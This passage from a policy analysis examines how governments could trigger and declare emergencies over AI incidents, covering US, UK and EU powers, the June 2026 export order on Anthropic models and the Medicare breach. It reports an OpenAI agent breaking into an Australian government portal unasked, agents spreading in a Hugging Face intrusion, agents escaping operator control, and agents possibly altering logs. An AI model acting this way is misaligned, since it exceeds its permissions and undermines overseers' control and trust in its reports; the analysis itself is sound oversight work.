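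Numerical triggers work best when engineers can calculate the number. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare nuclear regulation in the United States and Britain. American operators must show that the risk of a damaged reactor core stays below one in 10,000 per reactor per year, while British operators must show that they have reduced risks as far as is technically and economically feasible, and the regulator judges each plant separately. These rules cover running a plant, not declaring an emergency, but they show that a safety system can rest on either a fixed number or a regulator's judgment. Behrens and Özcan think AI has neither, only a loosely defined condition that may or may not lead to a loosely defined action.

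### Designs that combine the two

A government can make one step automatic and leave the next to an official.

| Design | What happens automatically | What an official decides | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | The whole response starts | Nothing | The rule measures the wrong thing |
| Automatic convening | Named people meet within a fixed time | Whether to activate the plan or declare an emergency | They meet, ask for more information and go home |
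| Activation unless someone objects | The plan starts when a time limit expires | Whether to stop it | The official objects out of habit, or is afraid to object |
| Fully discretionary | Nothing | Everything | Nobody decides |

Meetings can be called automatically even on weak evidence, because they take little effort. With the detector described earlier, officials would attend about 11 meetings in 19 years, about one of them for a real emergency. PPD-41 comes close to this design for infrastructure operators on its special list, but only after someone has judged the incident significant. A better rule would depend on a fact that a duty officer can check, such as a report from a victim. It would also require the meeting to end with a written decision and a time for the next review, so that if officials do nothing, they have at least decided to.

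A stronger rule is to activate the plan unless an official objects. An official who is asleep or undecided then can't block it, but one who sees an obvious false alarm can still stop it. The objection is made in writing, so a later reviewer can see what the official knew. A 2009 review of America's terrorism alerts recommended a similar default, under which alerts would expire unless officials justified keeping them.

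The default could become a formality. An official who expects blame for stopping a response that was needed may never object, which would make the plan fully automatic. An official who faces too many alarms may object out of habit. A government could limit both problems by tracking how often officials object and how often they are right, and by keeping the automatic part of the plan easy to reverse.

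Chatham House's contingency powers would benefit from the same distinction. Demanding data from a developer and opening a channel to other governments take little effort and are reversible, so they could start automatically. Temporary limits on a widely used system could harm hospitals and businesses that had no part in the incident, so a short period for objections, with judicial review afterwards, seems wiser.

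### Applying the designs to AI before anyone is hurt

Gomez and colleagues propose an immediate-escalation gate that treats stolen weights, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of the developer's control alike. The health regulations suggest separating these events instead of handling them all like smallpox. The following version is illustrative, and its time limits are invented.

| Group in the health regulations | Possible AI equivalent | What would happen automatically |
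|---|---|---|
| Always notify | Theft of the weights of a model with a dangerous capability | The developer reports the theft, officials meet within 6 hours, and the response plan starts after 24 hours unless a named official objects in writing |
| Always apply the test | An agent escapes its operator's control, or a model appears to have helped with a weapon | The developer reports the event, and an analyst applies a short test within a day. Officials meet at once if the agent is still running |
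| Apply the test to other worrying events, including those with unknown causes | Several hospitals report unexplained delays in treating sepsis | An analyst applies the same test before anyone has proved that AI is responsible |

Weight theft is the best candidate for a strong default. Investigators can verify it, it should be rare, and nobody can retrieve every copy once thieves have shared the weights. The trigger could be that the developer finds someone has taken the weights, or fails to rule this out within 12 hours. Without the second condition, a developer could avoid the trigger by never finishing its investigation. An alarm from a monitoring tool shouldn't be the trigger, since a large data transfer may be a routine backup.

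The response also has to fit the event. When a model is stolen, the automatic steps should bring in the police and intelligence agencies, ask cloud companies to look for the stolen copy, and warn the people who guard against the harms it could cause. These might include companies that make DNA to order, if the model could help someone make a pathogen. Shutting down the developer's own service would not affect the thieves' copy. An official might object because the stolen file was incomplete, or because the model was no more dangerous than ones anyone can download.

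Loss of control needs more judgment because minor cases are common. Even a trigger limited to the episodes on the Mitiga co-founder's list that reached an outside party would have started a national plan nearly once a week between July and October 2026, and officials would soon have learned to object automatically.

The Hugging Face intrusion also shows that a trigger's usefulness depends on whose report can activate it. A trigger based on the developer's knowledge would have added little, because OpenAI had begun stopping the tests before it realized its agents were involved in the attack. If a victim's report had been enough to convene officials, they might have met on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced the break-in and the agents were still moving through OpenAI's internal networks.

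Help with weapons is the least suitable for an automatic response. A student, a novelist and a terrorist can ask a chatbot similar questions about a toxin, and a rule that counts alarming words would mostly flag students and novelists. An analyst could ask whether the answer went beyond what a textbook contains, whether the user seems to have the means to act on it, and whether the same method works on other models. Answering those questions requires a specialist with security clearance, and a plan that depends on one needs to name that person and a substitute for absences.

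## Who may declare, and how does a technical warning reach political leaders?

Even when a plan names a specialist and a substitute, someone with legal authority still has to act on their conclusions. In the United States, Britain and the EU, the bodies that know most about AI models have very little power to give orders. A warning has to pass through several steps to reach the people who do have that power, and few of them could check a claim about a model themselves.

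Two cases from 2026 show how much depends on the route a technical warning takes to political leaders. A warning about an Anthropic model led to a government order three days after the model's release. News that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal took three months to reach the prime minister's office.

Any emergency power comes with four decision rights: who may propose using it, who decides, who can block the decision, and who ends it.

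### From NIST to the President

| Body | Legal power in an AI emergency | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI centre | Tests models that companies agree to share | Can't compel a company to do anything |
| CISA | Helps victims, and can direct civilian federal agencies to disconnect a product | Can only advise most companies |
| National Security Council | Brings departments together and advises the President | Has no power of its own over companies |
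| Secretary of Homeland Security | Makes the declaration under the 2021 law, which mostly releases money | Can't order a company to shut down a system |
| Secretary of Commerce | Can require a company to get a licence before it exports a technology | Can't use export law against Americans' use of a model at home |
| President | Can declare a national emergency and use powers in other statutes | Congress wrote none of those powers with AI in mind |

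NIST's centre is the natural place for a technical warning to start, but it has the least power. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could get a warning to the President's advisers sooner, though critics fear that political staff will soften the findings. An informal channel also depends on who holds each job.

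The President can declare a national emergency under a 1976 law that doesn't define one. The declaration only allows him to use powers in more than 100 other provisions, and he must first specify which ones. The best known is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows the government to block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. It applies only to threats that come largely from abroad. A foreign state's theft of model weights would meet that condition, but an AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco probably wouldn't.

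Other statutes fit no better. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the President can close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one, but it is unclear whether a data centre is such a facility. The Stafford Act, the main disaster law, provides money and help. Its "major disaster" category covers natural catastrophes, and otherwise only fires, floods and explosions. Its "emergency" category covers any occasion when the President decides that states need federal help, usually after a governor asks. If the faulty hospital model overwhelmed emergency departments in one state, the President could send doctors under this law but couldn't order the developer to withdraw the update.

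Governors may have firmer powers. California's governor can proclaim a state of emergency when conditions put people or property in extreme peril and are likely to be too much for any one county to handle. The statute lists cyberterrorism among the possible causes, and the list is not exhaustive. During the emergency, the governor can suspend some state rules and commandeer private property, with compensation. One precedent for treating a software problem as an emergency is Louisiana, where the governor declared one in July 2019 after ransomware hit several school districts.

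A warning also has a short path to the governor in California, because the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, is part of the governor's office. On paper, the governor could take control of a data centre in San José more directly than the President could. The company would surely sue, however, and copies of the model in Virginia would keep running.

### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

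President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). They answer to the President and his chief of staff.

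The Force has two main tasks, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It must report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. It is also expected to examine how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and hacks, and how they could respond better with their existing powers.

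No published text found so far gives the Force power to give companies orders, declare an emergency or spend emergency money. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes it as a coordinator rather than a conventional regulator. A presidential announcement couldn't create new powers over companies, because those come from Congress. The Force's four leaders keep the powers of their own offices. For example, the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from a company it suspects of deceiving consumers. But none of the four is an official of the Commerce Department, which holds the export power, or the Department of Homeland Security, which can make the statutory cyber declaration.

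The Force could still matter a great deal, because its leaders can take a warning straight to the President and NIST's centre can't. Its review of incident reporting is also the most obvious chance to decide who must pass on a warning, and to whom.

### The June order to Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a Commerce Department letter barring foreign nationals from using either model, anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

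The warning had come through private contacts. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) relays press reports that a security researcher at Amazon told the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told US officials. The Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director then called Anthropic's chief executive. Few researchers work for someone who can get a cabinet member's attention, so the speed of this case is weak evidence of how the next warning will reach political leaders.

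The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly. The letter cited two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, a regulation on foreign military intelligence, supplied the formal ground for the order. HEAL Security describes that ground as an unacceptable risk that the models would serve a "military-intelligence end use".

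Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this odd, because the regulation concerns a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, while the order covered all foreign nationals. The department also didn't say which military uses it had in mind. A bigger doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an "export" at all, since the user receives answers but never the model's weights. In 2016 the department said that merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the legal framework plausible on its face, but notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. Legislators seem to have thought the law didn't already cover it. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but no ruling found so far settles the question.

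The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method for bypassing Fable's safeguards could make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that exposed minor flaws. The company later tested other models and said all of them, including some much weaker ones, could produce the report's only demonstration of an attack.

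Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and the government published no evidence of its own. Outsiders therefore can't say whether the order was a false alarm, though it was an expensive one if the company's tests were sound.

The department eased the order on 26 June, allowing more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos, and lifted it on 30 June, after 18 days. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on future releases. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests.

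The Commerce Department can therefore use a licence requirement to shut down any American model with many foreign users, at least until a court rules otherwise. The requirement it imposed took effect immediately, without a published standard or a declaration of emergency. This power would be much less useful against an agent that had already escaped, because a licence requirement binds only the company.

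### Britain: a committee without powers and an Act without precedents

In Britain, a warning would probably start at the AI Security Institute, a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test models by agreement with developers and have no statutory power to demand access to a model or restrict it. They would pass the warning to the department's ministers.

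The next step depends on what the AI system has done, because British emergency planning puts one "lead department" in charge of each kind of emergency. The science department is the obvious lead for an agent that escapes its controls. If the hospital model fails, the health department has the better claim, because patients are in danger. If the event looks like a hack, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, will have the facts. A real incident could easily be all three, and the officials who understand the model might then work for a department that isn't in charge.

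COBR, the crisis committee, exists partly to resolve this. The Cabinet Office convenes it, usually after talking to the lead department and the prime minister's office, and the prime minister or the lead department's minister chairs it. COBR has no legal powers, so ministers act under their own powers. This makes it easy to call a meeting on weak evidence, as ministers and officials did for the CrowdStrike outage.

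The strongest powers are in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act defines an emergency by its effects, including a threat of serious damage to human welfare through loss of life or through disruption of health services, money, energy or communications. Nobody has to prove that AI was the cause. Ministers can then make emergency regulations if three conditions hold:

- an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur
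- the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it
- the need is urgent, and existing law would be too slow or too weak.

The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including banning an activity or requisitioning property. The King makes them on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them alone if involving the King would cause serious delay. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. Even approved regulations lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

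No government has used these powers, even for Covid-19, partly because other laws were available. An AI emergency might meet the third condition more easily, since no British statute lets a minister order a developer to switch off a model. But most of the leading models run on American companies' servers, often abroad, so British regulations could more easily cut off British users than stop the models.

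### The EU: an alert to Brussels and a decision by the presidency

Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of outside experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give its reasons in writing. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, may then demand information or evaluate the model after informing a board of national representatives. This first step is better defined than anything in the American or British system, but the Commission is not required to act on an alert.

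Political leaders have a separate mechanism, the Integrated Political Crisis Response, which member states set up in 2013. It has three levels. At the first, officials share existing reports on a web platform. At the second, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service write regular analyses. The third, full activation, adds crisis meetings where ambassadors or ministers can prepare decisions for the Council, which represents national governments.

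The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency decides whether to activate the arrangements in full, after consulting the affected states. Any member state can request full activation. It is automatic only if a country invokes the EU treaties' solidarity clause after a terrorist attack or disaster. The clause covers man-made disasters, so an AI failure could qualify if it overwhelmed the country's own resources.

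The AI Act doesn't connect the panel's alert to the presidency, so someone at the Commission would have to pass it on. The presidency could then expand the arrangements as the evidence grew. For example, it began information-sharing on the new coronavirus in January 2020 and moved to full activation in March.

Activation creates no new powers over companies. The Commission keeps its existing powers under the laws it enforces, and national governments keep theirs. In May 2024, France blocked TikTok in its Pacific territory of New Caledonia as an emergency measure during riots. The country's highest administrative court later ruled the block unlawful. The judges accepted that a prime minister may suspend such a service in exceptional circumstances, but only for a limited time and while officials look for a milder alternative. A government that suspended an AI model could expect similar questions.

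### Who may propose, decide, block and end

The table sets out the formal rights. Informally, a president or prime minister can usually stop a minister from acting.

| Power | Propose | Decide | Block | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber declaration (2021 law) | CISA or other advisers | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the National Cyber Director | No other official has a formal veto | Lapses after 120 days unless the secretary renews it |
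| US export order to one company | Any agency with evidence | Commerce Department | A court, though the 2018 Act limits judicial review | Commerce Department |
| US national emergency | Any adviser | President | Congress by joint resolution, which the President can veto | President, or after a year without renewal |
| California state of emergency | Local leaders or state officials | Governor | Nobody in advance | Governor or the legislature |
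| COBR meeting | Lead department | Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office | Prime minister | The chair |
| UK emergency regulations | Ministers | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Parliament or a court | Lapse after 30 days |
| EU crisis response | Any member state | Council presidency | No state has a formal veto | Council presidency |
| Restriction of a general-purpose model in the EU | AI Office staff, sometimes after a panel alert | European Commission | EU courts | European Commission |

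The technical body cannot make the decision under any of these powers, which is reasonable because the decision may close businesses or restrict rights. But almost none of the powers requires anyone to consider the body's proposal. An engineer at NIST's centre who thinks a model should be offline tonight can write a memo, but no rule sets who must answer it or when.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of a test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Nobody had asked it to break in. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached patients' records.

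The government later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs events from those documents.

| Date in Australia | Days since the breach | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | 54 | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of old test runs |
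| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare's systems, at 2:42 a.m. Nobody notices the email that day |
| 11 September | 84 | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | 88 | The team confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency |
| 17 September | 90 | Advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services |
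| 19 September | 92 | The offices of the prime minister, his deputy and several other ministers, as well as the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute |

OpenAI had sent its email to an address where the public reports security flaws, and Services Australia handled it like any other tip. Staff checked the claim, took the portal offline and graded the incident "low" in impact. The grade was defensible for the damage to Medicare, but it didn't reflect what the agent might do elsewhere. At first, the agency planned to tell the minister's office at a regular catch-up.

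On the ninth day, one of the minister's staff asked by text message whether the agency had involved the AI Safety Institute. The agency's security chief said it had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying the breach, fixing the flaw and looking for other traces. He was doing his own job properly, but it doesn't seem to have been anyone's job to tell the institute.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" (Zimmermann, 2026, *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*).

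At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted more facts before telling anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that, when asked why OpenAI hadn't gone to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The company now promises to give notice even when its information is incomplete, and Kwon said it had told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government is considering.

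Of the 92 days, 54 passed before OpenAI is known to have recorded the breach, and another 29 before it wrote to anyone in Australia. The government took the last nine. Even a perfect process inside government would therefore have saved at most nine days, while earlier detection or a legal deadline for OpenAI would have saved much more. But nine days would be far too long if an agent were still active.

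### Where a warning gets stuck

Each handoff is a chance for a warning to stop. The Medicare warning went from OpenAI to the agency's cybersecurity team, then to its security chief, the minister's advisers, the minister, and finally the prime minister's office. If each recipient passes on 90% of the serious warnings they see, and they judge independently, the share that survives five handoffs is:

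0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

With two handoffs it is 81%. People can pass on too little without being careless, because most tips to a public security inbox are minor, and a security chief who sent them all to the minister would soon lose the minister's attention.

Secrecy causes a different kind of delay. If the evidence about a model comes from an intelligence agency, an engineer who could test that evidence may lack the clearance to read it, and the developer may not know what to fix. The Commerce Department's letter in June contained no details of the security concern, so Anthropic had to infer from conversations which report the government had seen. Withholding details can be justified, because a description of a working attack also helps attackers.

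Officials may also be unable to judge what they are told. In June, one side described a cyber weapon and the other described routine work on minor flaws. To choose between those accounts, a cabinet member needs someone to run the same prompts on the same model, and on weaker models for comparison.

Finally, the developer usually holds the evidence. Services Australia could check its own logs for signs that the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted, but it couldn't see the agent's instructions or what else the agent had tried. Searching the records is also expensive. In the week before the Sydney hearing, OpenAI said it was searching about 50 petabytes of data for incidents of this kind, using around 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. At that rate, NIST's AI centre would spend its annual budget in 20 days. Even an investigator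 with the full record may struggle to reproduce an event, because an AI system can behave differently under similar conditions, according to participants in NIST's workshop cited in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a duty officer for AI incidents, available day and night on a published phone number. The officer could summon named people from the cyber agency, the AI testing body and the affected department within two hours, without anyone's permission, but couldn't declare an emergency or give orders to a company. If OpenAI's email had gone to such an officer on 10 September, the AI Safety Institute could have known about it that morning, and the prime minister's office soon after.

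Staffing one post around the clock takes at least four people on 40-hour weeks, and about six to cover holidays and illness. At an assumed $200,000 each, six people would cost $1.2 million a year, or 12% of the budget of NIST's centre. Senior people's time in the meetings would be a larger expense. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents with its agents, so the officer also needs the right not to convene a meeting, provided they log a one-sentence reason. Departments may resent an official who can summon their staff, so the power would have to come from the head of government.

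Governments need a small team that can reproduce a disputed technical finding within a day. The team would need computing power, secure storage for dangerous prompts and standing agreements with developers. A shared scale would help it explain its results. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's own account, the June technique would have scored low on the first of these. But developers have a stake in low scores, so a government should run the tests itself even if it adopts the scale.

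Classified evidence is harder to handle with simple measures. Intelligence agencies sometimes write a short version of a report that people without clearance can read. A duty officer could ask for one within hours, and could keep a list of engineers with clearance to consult on the details. The short version might still reveal a source or show someone how to carry out the attack, and an agency that fears this will write too little to help anyone.

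Likely victims can depend less on developers by keeping their own records. In TechRadar, a contributor from the security company Mitiga advises organisations to store logs where an agent can't alter them, and to treat the agent's account of its actions as a claim rather than evidence. Keeping logs for longer costs money and puts more personal data at risk. It also helps only victims who check them, and Services Australia apparently had no reason to check until OpenAI wrote to it.

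Orders to companies need their own rules. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. A statute could let a named official suspend a model immediately, provided that the company receives written reasons within 72 hours, a judge can review them, and the order ends after 14 days unless the official renews it. Under those rules, Anthropic would have had its reasons by the evening of 15 June, and the Commerce Department would have had to justify the last four days of the suspension. However, a cautious official might wait until the reasons were ready before acting, which would defeat the purpose of allowing immediate suspension.

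## Why might leaders declare too late, too early or not at all?

A leader with clear legal powers and good technical advice can still make the wrong decision, because a declaration also affects votes, trade and the leader's own power. No government appears to have declared an emergency over an AI incident, so researchers can't measure these pressures directly. They have measured them for storms, epidemics and political unrest, and some of their findings probably apply to AI.

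### Disaster aid and close elections

After a flood or hurricane, a US governor can ask the president to declare a disaster, which releases money through the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The president can refuse without giving a reason.

Garrett and Sobel (2002), in *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments*, looked for political favour in the declarations of 1991 to 1999. They scored each state's importance to a president as:

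importance = *E* × (1 − 4(*X* − 0.5)²),

where *E* is the state's number of electoral votes and *X* is the share of presidential elections from 1956 to 1996 that Democrats won there. A state with 20 electoral votes scores 20 if the two parties won equally often, and about 7 if one of them won 90% of the time. States with higher scores got more declarations, even after allowing for the number of disasters that insurers had recorded.

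Other researchers often cite the paper for a different result, that politics explains nearly half (44.5%) of disaster relief. That figure concerns the influence of Congress. Once the president had declared a disaster, a state received about $31 million more for each of its members on the House subcommittees that oversaw FEMA. A later study, *The Political Economy of FEMA*, found that this effect disappeared after FEMA became part of the Department of Homeland Security, but that politically important states still got more declarations.

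In *Political Disaster*, Reeves (2011) studied US presidential disaster declarations from 1981 to 2004, using insurers' estimates to control for damage. From 1989 onward, an electorally highly competitive state could expect 0.87 declarations a year, compared with 0.43 for an uncompetitive one. The gap did not exist before the Stafford Act of 1988, which widened the president's discretion. A declaration in an election year also gained the president's party more than one percentage point of the state's vote.

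These results have weaknesses. Ronald Reagan left office at about the time the law changed, so a change of president could explain part of the difference. The effect also generally disappears if competitiveness is based on the latest election alone instead of an average of several. Reeves counted declarations, not requests, so competitive states may have received more because their governors asked more often.

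In Harvard Magazine's *The Politics of Disaster*, Reeves calls actual need the best predictor of a disaster declaration, "bar none", with politics mattering in marginal cases. Schneider and Kunze (2025), in *Disastrous Discretion*, found the same pattern in hurricanes from 1965 to 2018. Declarations were unbiased after very strong and very weak storms, but after medium ones, areas governed by the president's party got up to twice as many. The bias accounted for 8.3% of relief spending, or about $400 million a year. According to *Make it Burn* (2024), a 2015 study by Gasper found that presidents also tend to approve declarations for less damage in election years if a state's vote is likely to be close.

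The partisan gap in disaster aid approvals seems to have grown recently. Lieb and Wildeman (2026), in *Trump approves 80% of GOP disaster aid — and 60% for Democrats*, compared presidents back to 1989 and found no other with so wide a gap. The White House denied any politicisation. The comparison doesn't adjust for damage, and in his first term Trump approved a larger share of requests from states that had voted against him. His second-term approvals have taken a month and a half on average, while every president from George H. W. Bush to Obama averaged less than two weeks.

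The results for medium storms are the most worrying for AI. Most AI incidents look ambiguous in their first days, when an analyst could defend rating them either yellow or orange, and politics has affected disaster declarations in similarly ambiguous cases. A president would have little room for favouritism if an AI system blacked out a large city.

### Why preparation earns few votes

A government that acts early on an AI warning is paying for prevention. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied whether voters reward prevention by comparing federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

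When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Only payments to individuals, such as grants to farmers who had lost crops, had this effect. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented an average of about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run, though the next project might do less good. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

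Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% would put relief first. Respondents also favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. They suggest that real voters hear little about prevention but do hear about relief, because it follows a newsworthy disaster. Both papers could be right, since people can't reward a policy they haven't heard of.

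A minister who suspends a hospital model early has the same problem, since patients will notice only the longer queues. Publishing evidence of what might have happened otherwise would help if Gilens and colleagues are right, but not much if voters don't value prevention.

### WHO's delay over Ebola

The World Health Organization (WHO) announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March 2014. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the epidemic was out of control. WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared a global emergency on 8 August, 138 days after the announcement. More than 900 people had died by then, and the final toll was over 11,000.

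WHO commissioned an independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain. In its July 2015 report, the panel called the delay unjustifiable and blamed it on unreliable reports of how far the disease had spread, poor communication within WHO and difficult negotiations with the affected countries. Internal messages that the Associated Press published in March 2015 showed that officials worried a declaration could anger those countries, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca.

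The worry about economies was reasonable, because the panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member countries imposed travel bans or other measures beyond what WHO advised. A country that reports an outbreak can therefore expect restrictions that hurt its economy, which gives the next country a reason to delay reporting.

The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because every earlier Ebola outbreak had ended after at most a few hundred cases. WHO could formally declare only a global emergency or nothing, so the panel recommended an intermediate alert that WHO could use sooner. A second panel, convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, wanted a standing committee protected from political pressure to make the declaration. Countries have instead left the decision to the Director-General, who acted much faster over Ebola in 2026.

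### Declaring an emergency to gain power

Leaders may also want an emergency for the powers it brings. About nine in ten constitutions around the world have emergency rules. In *Emergencies* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt measured how many advantages each constitution gives the executive during an emergency, then compared the number of deaths from natural disasters of similar severity.

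Countries whose governments had stronger emergency powers had more deaths in disasters, though they should have had fewer if those powers helped save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen their own position. Human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

This doesn't prove that emergency powers cause deaths, because countries don't adopt constitutions at random. A country with weak institutions might both give its president wide powers and handle floods badly. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that more power leads to a better response.

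*Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (2018) found that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. Governments whose constitutions made it easier to declare an emergency did so more often over natural disasters, but not clearly more often over political turmoil. A strict procedure may therefore discourage doubtful declarations after natural disasters without stopping a leader who feels threatened by political turmoil.

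### Which incentives carry over to AI?

The table separates what governments and companies are known to have done from guesses about their motives.

| Possible incentive | Likely error | What the record shows | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect investment in AI | Declaring late or never | No public record found so far shows a government declining to declare an AI emergency for this reason | Ministers may fear that investors will move their data centres elsewhere |
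| Stay ahead of rival states | Declaring late or never | The same | A government may refuse to pause its own companies while foreign ones continue |
| Avoid embarrassment over the government's own systems | Declaring late or never | Services Australia graded the Medicare breach "low" and first planned to tell the minister's office at a regular catch-up | Embarrassment may have played no part, since the known damage was small |
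| Gain new powers | Declaring too early | Two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act after the Hugging Face intrusion | A future official could exaggerate a danger to use such a power, but proposing a law isn't evidence of that motive |
| Gain an advantage over a company | Declaring too early | In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models without a published standard, and lifted the order after the company made commitments | An official could use the same power to extract favours or help a competitor. Nothing published shows that this happened |

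Of the incentives that shape disaster declarations, the electoral one applies least well to AI incidents. A disaster declaration sends money to voters, so presidents have a reason to issue them generously. An AI declaration would mostly restrict a product that voters and businesses use, so a president might be slower to make one in an electorally competitive state. That would change if the declaration also released compensation.

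Leaders can also stay silent about an AI incident much more easily than about a hurricane. Everyone can see a flooded city, but an official who learns from a developer that an AI agent has escaped may be one of a few dozen people who know. If the agent does no visible harm, the public may never learn that leaders had a decision to make.

### Why developers may stay silent

Officials can't decide anything until someone tells them, and the legal duties to report mostly begin with harm that a developer may never see.

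Money can also favour silence. Suppose that a report would cost the developer *R*, for example by delaying a product. If the developer hides the incident, there is a probability *q* that it comes out anyway, which costs an extra *P* in fines, lawsuits and lost trust. On money alone, the developer should report only if:

*R* < *qP*.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million, and one in five hidden incidents comes out. Hiding the incident costs more on average than reporting it only if *P*, the company's loss when a hidden incident comes out, exceeds $25 million. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so lawsuits and lost customers would have to make up the rest.

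OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion one day after discovering it, but took 29 days to tell anyone in Australia about the Medicare breach. It said it wanted more facts first. That may be true, but a company protecting its reputation would give the same explanation.

A government can raise *q* with audits and protection for whistleblowers. It can also lower *R*. Gomez and colleagues point to international aviation rules, which require no-blame investigations of near misses so that pilots can report mistakes without fear of punishment. A similar rule for AI could protect developers from fines for problems they report promptly, but not for problems they conceal or fail to fix. It shouldn't give them immunity for reckless tests just because they reported them.

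The second Ebola panel proposed that WHO praise countries that report outbreaks early and name those that delay. A regulator could do the same with AI companies, but only for incidents that eventually come to light.

### The civil-liberties case for narrow triggers

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, warned that fear of AI could make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency happens. It cited a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI will destroy humanity and another 46% thought this significantly or moderately likely. A governor who claimed emergency powers over AI might therefore meet little public resistance.

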